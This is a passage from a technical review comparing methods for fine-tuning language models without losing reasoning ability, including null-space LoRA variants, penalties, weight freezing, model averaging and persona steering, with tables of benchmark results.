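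They compared it with plain LoRA, MiLoRA, LoRA-Null and three other kinds of method: replay, self-distillation and NSCL. Replay mixed a small store of reasoning examples into LoRA training. The self-distillation method came from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues. NSCL, also called Adam-NSCL, trains all the weights and projects each layer's gradient onto the approximate null space at every step. The scores below are averages over the eight tasks.

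| Method | 3B: new task | 3B: MATH | 1.5B: new task | 1.5B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 63.8 | – | 80.1 |
| Plain LoRA | 85.4 | 8.3 | 81.5 | 9.4 |
| MiLoRA | 84.0 | 14.4 | 81.4 | 50.6 |
| LoRA-Null | 84.6 | 54.4 | 81.3 | 61.2 |
| Replay | 85.3 | 60.8 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.5 | 63.5 | 11.4 | 79.9 |
| NSCL | 84.7 | 63.6 | 80.3 | 78.8 |
| NB-LoRA | 85.5 | 63.4 | 81.2 | 80.0 |

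NB-LoRA learned the new tasks as well as plain LoRA did and lost less than half a point in mathematics. Only NSCL matched it on both measures. MiLoRA did little to protect the larger model, which suggests that a good starting point helps little if training can then move away from it. LoRA-Null protected the model much better. Fang and colleagues say that LoRA-Null leaves later updates unconstrained, so they probably tested version 1.

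Self-distillation preserved mathematical ability but taught the new tasks badly. The smaller model scored 11.4% on them, down from 33.3% before any training, and guessing would give at least 25% on most of them. Many of its answers must therefore have been in a form the grading software did not accept. This fits the earlier finding that self-distillation works poorly in small models.

A ninth task, choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs, gave less consistent results. On the 3B model, NB-LoRA scored 77.4% on tool use and 61.7% on MATH, against 79.0% and 58.2% for plain LoRA. On the 1.5B model, MiLoRA and replay scored zero on tool use and NSCL scored 6.5%, all below the model's 14.5% before training. Scores this low look more like the result of unsuitable training settings than of protection. The test also has only 62 questions, so each answer is worth 1.6 percentage points.

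The protection extended beyond the reference data. Fang and colleagues ran five tests on a single fine-tuned copy of each model, apparently the one trained on ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions. With NB-LoRA, the 3B model averaged 67.1%, down from 67.7% before training. Almost all of the difference came from MMLU-STEM, which has 3,018 science and technology questions, where accuracy fell from 65.9% to 63.6%. That drop is slightly less than two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples, so a small loss in science is possible. None of the five tests covers programming.

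### Lost skill or a habit of short answers

The same copy of the 3B model solved 84.2% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems before plain LoRA and none after. This is surprising, because even a model that answers without working through the steps should get some easy school problems right.

Sample responses in the paper suggest that the model trained with plain LoRA picked up the answer format of its commonsense training data. When asked how many vertical asymptotes a graph has, the original model factors the denominator, finds two values of x and answers 2. The LoRA model answers 6 in a single line that begins with the same words as every response in the training data. On GSM8K, it may have named an option, such as "answer2", where the grader expected a number, which would explain its score of exactly zero.

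The tool-use results also point to a learned habit. Tool-use responses do not follow the one-line commonsense template, and after plain LoRA training on them, the 3B model scored 58.2% on MATH and the 1.5B model scored 75.0% on GSM8K. The copy trained on ARC-Challenge scored only 8.9% on MATH. The amount of training cannot explain the difference, because tool-use training involved more updates. ARC-Challenge has about 1,100 training questions, so three epochs in batches of 16 make about 210 updates. The 2,513 tool-use examples make about 470, at twice the learning rate if plain LoRA used the same settings as NB-LoRA.

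The MMLU-STEM results offer weaker support. Plain LoRA lowered the 3B model's score from 65.9% to 42.0%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The multiple-choice format suits a model that has learned to name an option, but the 24-point drop could come from missing reasoning, damaged knowledge or both.

A habit is therefore the likelier explanation, though the experiments do not prove that the skill was intact. Sheikh's recovery tests could settle it.

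If plain LoRA mainly taught the model to answer in one line, NB-LoRA's advantage might be less significant, because training responses that include reasoning might prevent most of the damage without any null-space basis. The replay result is consistent with this, since a small store of worked solutions kept the 3B model at 60.8%. NB-LoRA might also have little damage to prevent in refusal training, where plain LoRA did well on larger reasoning models.

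### Cost and settings

On the 3B model, NB-LoRA trained 6.3 times as fast as NSCL and used less than half the peak memory. Most of that saving comes from training a low-rank correction instead of every weight. The timing test also used a batch size of one, so NSCL projected its gradients after every example. With the batch size of 16 used in the main experiments, it would project one-sixteenth as often, so the speed gap should be smaller.

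N takes up memory. For the average down-projection in the 3B model, N has 11,008 rows and about 4,960 columns, or 55 million numbers, more than twice as many as the matrix it protects. After training, one can add BCNᵀ to W and discard N, so the finished model is no larger than the original.

The table gives the 3B model's results when the team varied three settings. The layers listed are those that received a correction. The defaults are all five types of matrix, 512 examples and a 99% threshold.

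| Setting | New tasks | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 85.4 | 63.4 |
| Attention layers only | 66.3 | 63.4 |
| MLP layers only | 84.8 | 63.3 |
| Attention and MLP up-projection | 84.9 | 63.5 |
| 64 reference examples | 85.5 | 63.3 |
| 32 reference examples | 85.2 | 61.7 |
| 90% threshold | 84.9 | 62.1 |
| 75% threshold | 84.9 | 48.1 |

Leaving out the down-projection lowers the score on the new tasks by half a point and avoids the largest bases. Adapting only the attention layers gave poor results on the new tasks. With 32 reference examples, most of the loss came from training on a single task, after which the model scored 49.2% on MATH.

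Fang and colleagues consider thresholds from 80% to 99% safe. The averages support that, but HellaSwag, the story-ending task, is an exception. After training on it, MATH accuracy was 57.3% at a threshold of 85% and 53.7% at 90%, compared with 63.5% at 99%. Lower thresholds did not improve accuracy on the new tasks, so there is little reason to go below 99%.

They also tested whether training on successive tasks would use up the free directions. They trained each model on all eight commonsense tasks together, added the correction to the weights, and computed a new basis that protected common sense as well as mathematics. Then they trained each model on tool use. The 3B model's tool-use score rose to 74.2%, while common sense stayed at 84.7% and MATH at 63.9%. Between 23% and 33% of the directions were still free, depending on the type of layer.

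### OPLoRA and the strongest directions of the weights

Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, choose what to protect by looking at the weights. They assume that the most important knowledge lies in the k directions with the largest singular values. With the matching output directions in the columns of U and the input directions in the columns of V, the update is

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ) BA (I − VVᵀ).

The right-hand factor removes an input's protected components before the correction sees them, and the left-hand factor removes protected components from the result.

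A small example shows why both factors are necessary. Let W have rows (5, 0) and (0, 1), so it maps its strongest input direction, (1, 0), to (5, 0). Let the unprotected update have rows (a, b) and (c, d). The input (1, 0) then maps to (5 + a, c). The left-hand factor alone would remove a and b but leave c, which turns the output away from its original direction. With both factors, only d remains, and (1, 0) still maps to (5, 0).

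Xiong and Xie prove that, in general, all k protected singular values and their directions stay the same however long training lasts. But the proof does not limit d. If d grew to 10, the protected direction would survive but no longer be the strongest. OPLoRA can therefore still create the "intruder dimensions" that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting.

OPLoRA's benefits were mostly small. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on commonsense questions and tested them on mathematics, programming and reading. With 16 or 128 protected directions, OPLoRA beat plain LoRA by no more than a point on any test. For Llama with 16 directions, all three scores were identical to plain LoRA's, which suggests either no effect or a copying error. After training on mathematics, Llama scored 67.3% on easy science questions with OPLoRA and 62.2% with plain LoRA, but MiLoRA reached 67.1%.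 The paper gives no scores from before training, so its results rank the methods without showing how much the models forgot.

Commonsense training does not always cause the collapse seen in the NB-LoRA experiments. Xiong and Xie used the same collection of commonsense questions, but plain LoRA still left Qwen with 50.4% on MathQA, which is multiple choice, and 58.6% on the programming problems in MBPP. The two teams used different models and settings, however. MiLoRA and LoRA-Null scored only 2.6% and 19.8% on MBPP, well below plain LoRA, although they beat it in Fang and colleagues' tests.

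OPLoRA added only about an hour to Llama's training time, which rose from 5 hours 13 minutes to 6 hours 12 minutes. Finding the singular directions took about five more minutes.

### Penalties instead of fixed limits

A penalty discourages changes in protected directions without forbidding them. LaLoRA, from *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, puts a separate price on each number in the LoRA correction:

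L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Here θᵢ⁰ is the starting value of the parameter θᵢ, and Fᵢ is its average squared gradient on reference data. Near a minimum of the old loss, Fᵢ approximates the curvature, so the penalty most strongly discourages changes to the parameters that old skills are most sensitive to.

Fᵢ is zero for every entry in A if it is measured before training, because the gradient for A is proportional to B, and B usually starts at zero. The penalty then restrains only B, so A can turn towards new input directions whose importance was not measured.

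Even so, LaLoRA reduced forgetting. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and tested common sense before and after, so this experiment also protected other abilities during reasoning training rather than protecting reasoning. LaLoRA ended with 64.9% accuracy on common sense and 24.0% on GSM8K, compared with 60.9% and 24.8% for plain LoRA. A simpler penalty with every Fᵢ equal to 1 gave 63.3% and 24.8%, and MiLoRA gave 62.3% and 24.2%. Weighting the penalty by curvature therefore seems to add a point or two of commonsense accuracy. A single batch from each of three reference datasets was enough to estimate the curvature, and more elaborate estimates did no better.

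*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), or RPSFT, is a penalty for full fine-tuning. Like OPLoRA, it protects the strongest singular directions of the original matrix W₀:

L = L_new + λ Σ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²,

where the sum runs over the weight matrices and U and V contain 768 directions each. In the two-by-two case with one protected direction, this penalises only a. The entries b and c remain free, even though c turns the strongest output direction. The method's name therefore promises more than the formula delivers. The researchers did measure less rotation after training, but they looked at no more than the 512 strongest directions. Those lie inside the protected block, where the penalty does resist turning.

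They chose these directions for their overlap with the ones to which the loss is most sensitive. In the first attention layer, a block with 5% of the entries held about 20% of the squared gradient, which is four times its share, though most of the squared gradient was still outside the block.

The team trained three assistants on mathematical reasoning and tested what happened to six other abilities, including science questions, instruction following and safety.

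| Model | Mathematics: before, SFT, RPSFT | Other tests: before, SFT, RPSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6, 25.7, 26.0 | 41.6, 43.3, 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5, 37.8, 39.2 | 54.1, 52.7, 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7, 25.7, 26.9 | 47.3, 41.1, 42.8 |

RPSFT recovered about half of the loss on the 7B model and a quarter on the 3B model, and it improved mathematics slightly. It did little to preserve safety. The 3B model's score fell from 65.9 to 60.0 with ordinary training and to 60.8 with RPSFT. The penalty increased computing time by 6% and raised peak memory from 32 to 53 gigabytes.

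### Where reasoning lies in the weights

OPLoRA and RPSFT are both based on the view that the strongest singular directions carry the abilities worth keeping. However, Bilgin, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue in *PALoRA* that reasoning is spread over both strong and weak directions, so protecting only the strongest misses much of it.

To find the directions that a skill uses, they first train the model on that skill but allow only its singular values to change. Each singular value sᵢ becomes zᵢsᵢ, and reinforcement learning on GSM8K, for example, adjusts the factors zᵢ. The 64 directions whose factors move furthest from 1 count as critical. The team then teaches the model new facts through LoRA with the loss

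L = L_new + λ Σ ‖(BA)ᵀuᵢ‖²,

where the sum runs over the critical output directions uᵢ in every MLP matrix. If the first direction in the two-by-two case were critical, this would penalise a and b.

The most useful experiment compares ways of choosing the 64 directions. The team taught 1,000 facts from TriviaQA to Llama 3.1 8B and then tested the model on GSM8K.

| Protected directions | Facts recalled | GSM8K |
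|---|---|---|
| Largest change in zᵢ | 60.5 | 80.1 |
| Largest singular values | 57.4 | 77.6 |
| Random | 61.3 | 72.6 |

Only 2.3% of the directions selected by training on GSM8K were among the 64 strongest. Choosing at random from all 4,096 would give about 1.6%, so the critical directions are scattered.

But the strongest directions matter too. Protecting them scored 4.9 points higher than protecting random ones, a gap of nearly three standard errors if the scores are treated as independent samples. Protecting the directions the team chose added another 2.5 points, but that is only 1.6 standard errors. Scores varied by a similar amount when the team changed the number of protected directions: 79.8% with 16, 77.9% with 32 and 80.1% with 64. The experiment therefore partly supports both views, but it gives stronger support to the one Bilgin and colleagues set out to correct.

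The paper also includes a theorem that the critical directions cannot all be among the k strongest. But the theorem assumes that the skill depends on inputs nearly perpendicular to those k directions, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Bilgin and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be weaker for skills that line up with the strongest directions.

After learning 1,000 facts, the model scored 81.1% on GSM8K with PALoRA, 76.7% with OPLoRA and 72.3% with plain LoRA. These scores need careful comparison because PALoRA's formula adds the correction to weights that have already had extra mathematics training, which had raised the score from 78.5% to 83.9%. Measured from those starting points, PALoRA lost 2.7 points, and OPLoRA lost 1.9 if it started from the original model. In science and programming, the two methods finished within about a point of each other. PALoRA also protected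 less as the correction grew, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 80.1% to 72.3% when the LoRA rank rose from 16 to 32.

NB-LoRA suggests that singular values may be the wrong place to look. A direction can be weak in the weights and still carry information in every line of a solution, or strong in the weights and idle during mathematics. The inputs show directly which directions a skill uses. The methods also protect very different amounts:

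| Method | Restrained entries in the two-by-two case | Directions protected in each matrix |
|---|---|---|
| NB-LoRA, if reasoning inputs lie along (1, 0) | a and c | 55–71% of input directions, on average |
| OPLoRA | a, b and c | 16 or 128 |
| RPSFT | a | 768 |
| PALoRA, if the first direction is critical | a and b | 64 |

NB-LoRA may therefore do better because it protects many more directions, because it chooses them by their use, or both. To separate these explanations, one could give OPLoRA as many protected directions as NB-LoRA and train both on the same commonsense tasks.

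### Using NB-LoRA for safety or a persona

Of these methods, NB-LoRA has the strongest evidence for protecting reasoning, and its commonsense data, like short refusals, contain no reasoning steps. This makes it a reasonable choice when a trainer must use a dataset like DirectRefusal and cannot rewrite it. As with null-space policy optimization, a reasoning model's long solutions may leave fewer directions free for fine-tuning.

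NB-LoRA might also be useful for training in stages. Plain LoRA caused a collapse when Sun, Zhang and colleagues followed SFT with DPO. A trainer could instead merge the SFT correction, compute a new basis from both reasoning problems and successful refusals, and then run DPO within that basis. The commonsense and tool-use sequence shows that two rounds of SFT can work this way, but Fang and colleagues did not try DPO.

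The selectivity that protects mathematical ability could be a drawback when training a persona. After commonsense training, the NB-LoRA model gave one-line answers to commonsense questions and full solutions to mathematics problems. A model trained to be warm might sound warm in conversation but neutral in a proof. Some developers would accept that, while others could adapt the reference data in the ways suggested for gradient projection, then measure the trait on both technical questions and ordinary conversation.

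## Freezing weights, averaging models and steering activations

NB-LoRA and null-space projection require a trainer to find the directions that reasoning uses in every layer. A trainer can avoid this by freezing the individual weights that matter most to reasoning, averaging the weights from before and after training, or setting a persona by changing activations instead of weights.

### Freezing the weights that reasoning needs

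Reasoning-preserved safety alignment (RPSA), which Chen, Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, freezes the weights most critical to reasoning during safety training. According to Xie and colleagues, it finds them using the diagonal of the Fisher information. For a single weight θᵢ, this is

Fᵢ = E[ (∂ log π(y|x)/∂θᵢ)² ],

where x is a reasoning problem and y is a response sampled from the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning breaks safety, explains why this measures importance. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the model's outputs move by approximately

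KL(π₀‖π) ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δθᵢ Δθⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of weights and Fᵢᵢ is the same as Fᵢ. If one ignores the pairs with i ≠ j, changing a weight with F = 4 by 0.01 moves the outputs by 0.0002, a hundred times as much as the same change to a weight with F = 0.04. LaLoRA uses the same scores to set a penalty, whereas freezing blocks the highest-scoring weights completely and leaves the rest free.

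A trainer could apply the idea as follows:

1. Sample the original model's responses to problems in mathematics, science and programming.
2. For each response, compute the gradient of its log probability and square every entry. Average the squares over all the responses.
3. Rank the weights by score and choose a share to freeze.
4. Run the safety training, but set the step for every frozen weight to zero.

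The model's own responses make poor reference data for OGPSA because their gradients average to zero, but they work here because the squared gradients do not. Adam also interferes less with freezing than with projection, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, so a gradient set to zero stays zero. Storing the scores takes as much space as a copy of the model. Once the trainer has chosen which weights to freeze, marking them takes one bit per weight, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

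Ignoring the pairs is a weakness because weights that look unimportant separately can do damage when they move together, and a safety update may move millions of them. Suppose two weights each have F = 1 and the entry linking them is 0.9. Raising both by 0.1 moves the outputs by 0.019, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount moves them by 0.001. The diagonal alone gives 0.01 in both cases.

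Xie and colleagues did not test how well RPSA works. Related evidence suggests that freezing weights need not prevent a model from learning to refuse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained only a rank-1 correction to one type of matrix in a third of the layers, and their model still became much safer. Testing whether the Fisher score picks the right weights requires a control that freezes the same number of weights at random, since freezing any weights reduces how much the model can change.

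Freezing could also preserve unsafe behaviour. Yisen Wang (2025), in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, found that removing neurons related to reasoning sharply reduced a model's harmful responses, while removing random neurons did not. Wang concludes that later training hides a model's safety mechanisms without erasing them. If so, RPSA may freeze some of the weights that hide them. Another possible explanation is that a model without its reasoning neurons is worse at writing a useful answer to a harmful request. Wang's remedy keeps the neurons and reactivates the safety mechanisms with a low-rank correction trained only on harmful inputs. Wang reports that reasoning performance held up.

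### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Averaging needs no reference data and works on a model that someone else has already trained, provided that the original is available. The merged weights are

θ = (1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after,

so λ = 0 gives the original model and λ = 1 the trained one. With LoRA, this amounts to multiplying the correction by λ, and one can try different values without saving a new model each time.

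A simple calculation shows why merged weights might be better than either original set. Suppose the reasoning loss is lowest at θ_before and rises with the square of the distance from it, and the safety loss does the same around θ_after. A model merged at a fraction λ of the way from θ_before to θ_after then suffers λ² of the damage to reasoning and keeps 2λ − λ² of the safety gain. At λ = 0.5, that is 25% of the damage and 75% of the gain.

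In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this method. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then trained it on preferences by repeatedly sampling several responses to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

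The team compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on the change in weights, LoRA, and a penalty on the change in output probabilities. All of them reduced forgetting but also lowered reward, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. Averaging also beat replay on two of three groups of tests, even when the replayed pretraining text was four times the size of the preference data. That text was still only about 0.01% of the model's original pretraining data.

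Lin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each network relies on a set of features, any of which may fail. The average of two networks draws on both sets, so it can still work when feature failures would cause either network alone to make errors. Averaging helps most where the two tasks can use the same features, and the team expected this in the early layers. When they averaged only those layers, both the reward and the test scores improved.

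Their layer-by-layer version, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), divides the network into parts, such as early, middle and late layers, and gives each part its own ratio. It searches for the ratios that maximise reward while keeping overall forgetting about the same. HMA improved on a single ratio for OpenLLaMA-3B and also worked on Mistral-7B. However, the tests covered common sense, reading and translation. The closest to a reasoning test was DROP, and none of the models wrote long chains of thought.

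### Averaging after safety training

Sun and colleagues tested averaging in their OGPSA experiments, and it did much worse. Each cell lists the scores before safety training, after it, and after averaging.

| Model | Training | IFEval | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 67.3, 57.1, 64.0 | 56.6, 97.3, 77.3 |
| | DPO | 67.3, 41.2, 63.4 | 56.6, 97.7, 73.2 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 67.3, 43.3, 62.1 | 56.6, 99.9, 83.3 |
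| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 64.3, 57.3, 61.7 | 44.8, 90.5, 66.7 |
| | DPO | 64.3, 63.2, 62.5 | 44.8, 63.6, 50.1 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 64.3, 51.9, 60.4 | 44.8, 95.5, 73.4 |

In five of the six cases, averaging recovered between 63% and 85% of the lost ability to follow instructions. But the merged models kept only 28% to 62% of the safety gain on StrongREJECT. The simple model predicts a better tradeoff. After SFT, averaging recovered 63% of Qwen's drop on IFEval, which should have left about 85% of the safety gain, but only 48% remained. The simple model describes losses rather than test scores, so an exact match was unlikely. A model may also need most of the update before it refuses reliably.

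These results provide little evidence about reasoning. Qwen lost about 3 points on GPQA after each of the two runs with DPO, and averaging recovered 0.7 points in one and 0.1 in the other. Llama's scores were again too close to chance to show a loss. The table also has only one merged model for each run, and a larger λ would have kept more of the safety gain. A fair comparison with OGPSA, which left every model safer than averaging did, would require results across the full range of λ.

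### Merging reasoning models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the result of merging depends heavily on which models one merges. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) describes merges of two versions of Qwen3, one that answers directly and one that thinks first. Giving the thinking version more weight generally raised both accuracy and the length of responses, and some merges were faster and more accurate than one of the original models. The transition was not linear, so a safety-trained model that has learned to think too briefly might recover its long reasoning over a narrow range of λ.

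*ReasonAny* (2026) reports merging a reasoning model that scored 87.2% on GSM8K with a separate safety model. The score fell to 50.4% with ordinary linear merging and to 0.5% with DARE, which deletes a random part of each model's changes and enlarges the rest. The two models had been trained differently, so averaging their weights may produce a model that does neither job well. Merging a model with its own earlier version should be less risky because the weights usually differ less, but long training at a high learning rate could increase the difference.

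Another option is to merge only some layers. *SafeMERGE* (2025) studies the reverse problem, restoring safety to models fine-tuned on GSM8K by merging them with a safety-aligned model. Merging as few as eight layers made the models much less harmful. Merging more layers improved safety but lowered mathematics scores. To protect reasoning, one could start from the safety-trained model and return selected layers to their original weights, much as HMA gives layers different ratios.

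### Choosing λ from a sweep

The trainer should build merged models with λ from 0 to 1 in steps of, say, 0.1, and test each for reasoning and the new behaviour. It is best to set a minimum safety score in advance, then choose the model with the highest reasoning accuracy among those that meet it. If accuracy or safety changes sharply between two neighbouring values of λ, it is worth testing more values between them.

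Maximising an average of the scores is less reliable, because the trainer's choice of how much each score counts can determine whether the merged model includes any safety training. *SLIM* (2026) describes a method that chooses the mixture of several specialised models with the best predicted average over instruction following, mathematics, code, multilingual tasks and safety. For Llama 3.1 8B, the safety model's share of the mixture was 0.30 when safety counted as much as the other scores, 0.13 when it counted three-quarters as much, and zero when it counted half as much.

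Safety can also disappear while the base model's share of a merge is still small. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports merging instruction-tuned models with their base models, with λ from 0.1 to 0.9. As the base model's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell and then levelled off near the base model's. Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge barely changed, so a trainer who checked only those would have missed the change in behaviour.

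As with checkpoints, the chosen model needs to be tested again on new questions. If eleven merged models were equally good and each score had an independent error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average.

### Persona vectors

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it reads and writes. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find the direction that corresponds to a trait. Grant and colleagues, who used the same method, describe the procedure:

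1. Have a model answer questions that tend to bring out the trait, once with a prompt to show it and once with a prompt to show its opposite.
2. Use a judge model to discard answers that do not fit their prompt.
3. Run the model to be steered on both sets and average its activations over all the response tokens, separately for each layer.
4. Subtract one average from the other:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite.

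If the averages in a layer with two activations were (3, 2) and (1, 2), then v would be (2, 0). To strengthen the trait while the model is in use, one adds a multiple of v to the activations h at every token:

h′ = h + cv.

A negative c suppresses the trait. The weights do not change, so one can remove the persona at any time.

Preventive steering instead adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, to keep the model from picking up that trait from its training data. Suppose fitting the data requires a component of 3 along v and the model produces 1. Ordinary training would raise the model's own component by 2. If the trainer supplies those 2 units, the model already fits the data in that direction, so its own component stays at 1. If the trainer supplies 3, training pushes the model's own component down to 0, and the finished model shows less of the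 trait than it did at the start.

Grant and colleagues observed both effects. After training on "evil" responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil without the vector and 33.3 with it. When they continued training an already evil model on the same kind of data, its score ended 61 points lower with the vector than with ordinary training. A random vector of the same length had almost no preventive effect.

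Preventive steering can also block traits that the trainer wants. Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with evil responses written entirely in capital letters. Adding the vector reduced the share of the model's output in capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering stopped nearly all of the evil and the capitals. A trainer creating a warm persona might add a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning to prevent the extra agreement with mistaken users that Ibrahim and colleagues found. This could also make the model less warm, so the trainer should measure both warmth and sycophancy.

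### What steering does to MMLU

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared steering a finished model with preventive steering, which applies the vector during training. Teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training data ended raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. For each method, they applied a hallucination vector in every layer, just strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level. Steering the finished model lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially reduced MMLU accuracy. With preventive steering, the model got 79% of the new facts right and maintained its MMLU accuracy. Preventive steering also had a negligible effect on MMLU when the training data were harmless.

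In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventive steering on two Qwen models and one Llama model. They trained each on sycophantic or hallucinated responses, using steering strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths. The baseline in each series was a model fine-tuned on the bad data without steering, so the results show that steering added little loss but don't show whether the model kept all its original ability.

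The steering only partly worked. Even at the highest strength, the models' hallucination scores stayed between 70% and 95%, and their sycophancy scores between 28% and 76%. Tang and colleagues may have seen a weaker effect than Chen and Arditi because they steered a single layer rather than all of them.

MMLU scores also failed to reflect large changes in safety. Training on hallucinated responses had made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. The hallucination vector reversed much of this, reducing the success rate of attacks on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4% for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. With the sycophancy vector, the rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9% for Llama. Each result comes from one run, so the small rise may be noise, but the falls on all three models are too large to dismiss as noise.

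Steering a finished model can harm performance much more. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer tool. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, and adjusts the features that distinguish examples of a requested behaviour. They asked for 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or formal, while two Llama models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A judge model scored the behaviour from 0 to 5.

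| Method | 8B: behaviour | 8B: MMLU | 70B: behaviour | 70B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 64.1 | 3.09 | 85.5 |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 66.2 | 3.11 | 86.9 |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3 | 3.57 | 73.4 |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 52.9 | 3.33 | 79.0 |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. Prompting did not reduce accuracy, but it also hardly changed the larger model's behaviour, so the methods were not compared at equal strength. The accuracy lost with Auto Steer varied widely between behaviours. The smaller model scored 60.8% when steered to be concise and 32.2% when steered to be humorous. Its text often became incoherent, and the team counted a response without a properly marked answer as wrong. Much of the damage may therefore come from pushing the activations too far. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026)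 cites earlier work in which moderate steering lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points and strong steering made the writing worse.

A gentler alternative is to intervene only when the model drifts from its persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other roles. Their "activation capping" changes the activations only when their component along this direction leaves its normal range, and then moves that component back to the edge of the range. If the lower limit were 2, a component of 3 would stay the same and one of 0.5 would rise to 2. Lu and colleagues report fewer harmful or bizarre responses without a loss of capability. The method suits a persona close to the default assistant because it keeps the model near that character.

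With a reasoning model, one could also steer only the final answer, after the chain of thought ends. The model would then reason exactly as it does without steering, at least in the first turn of a conversation. None of these studies tested this, and all the MMLU results above come from assistants that are not reasoning models.

### The claim that personality and reasoning are orthogonal

If persona and reasoning used perpendicular directions, it might be possible to change the persona without affecting reasoning. Zhixiang Wang (2025) claims in *The Geometry of Persona* to have found this in Qwen2.5, describing personality as "largely orthogonal to reasoning vectors" and reporting negligible loss on general benchmarks.

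Wang used the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion weights and 24 layers. Wang froze the first 20 layers and trained the last four to identify characters from samples of their speech. A linear probe on the model's final activations then predicted each character's Big Five traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model generated the target scores from a profile of each character.

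The probe's mean squared error was 0.0113, which Wang describes as about 99% accuracy. The typical error is the square root of this, about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. How good that is depends on how much the characters' scores vary, which Wang does not report. The probe would explain 86% of the variance if the scores were spread evenly across the scale, but it would do about as well as always guessing the average if their standard deviation were 0.11. Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about personality.

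The evidence for orthogonality is weaker still. The training loss includes the term

‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the columns of W are the probe's five trait directions. This pushes the directions to be perpendicular to one another, so finding them perpendicular afterwards is no discovery. It also concerns the angles between traits, such as openness and neuroticism, and not the angle between a trait and reasoning. Wang did not extract any reasoning vectors to compare them with. The other evidence is a two-dimensional map of the characters coloured by openness, but maps of this kind do not preserve angles.

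The paper also gives no scores on mathematics, programming or MMLU. Its steering test made the model more villainous and scored its "sanity", meaning the coherence of its text. Steering worked best in layers 14 to 16, where some strengths made the model more villainous without making its text incoherent. This doesn't show that the model's reasoning was preserved, because a model can write coherent text and still get arithmetic wrong.

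Even if a steering vector were orthogonal to the directions used for reasoning, adding it could still harm reasoning. A Qwen model rescales its activations to a standard size before each attention or MLP block. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to activations of length 10 gives a total length of 14.1, so after rescaling, the original content has only 71% of the strength it would have had without the added vector. The later blocks are also nonlinear, so they can mix directions that were separate in their input.

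Other work suggests that persona and ways of thinking partly overlap. Lu and colleagues computed activation vectors for hundreds of roles in three larger models and found the main directions along which the vectors differ. In Gemma 2 27B, the second main direction runs from informal roles, such as a bartender, to systematic ones, such as a theorist. Moving a model along that direction might well change how carefully it works through a problem, though Lu and colleagues did not measure this.

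Steering vectors can also improve reasoning, so their overlap with persona vectors can be tested directly. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training only vectors added to the activations raised a base model's average score on six mathematics tests from 21.5% to 25.8%, compared with 28.4% for training all the weights. One could measure the angles between such vectors and persona vectors in the same model, with random directions as the baseline. It is more important to measure the model's accuracy on MATH-500 or OlympiadBench at several strengths of persona steering, and to compare the results with those for a random vector of the same length.
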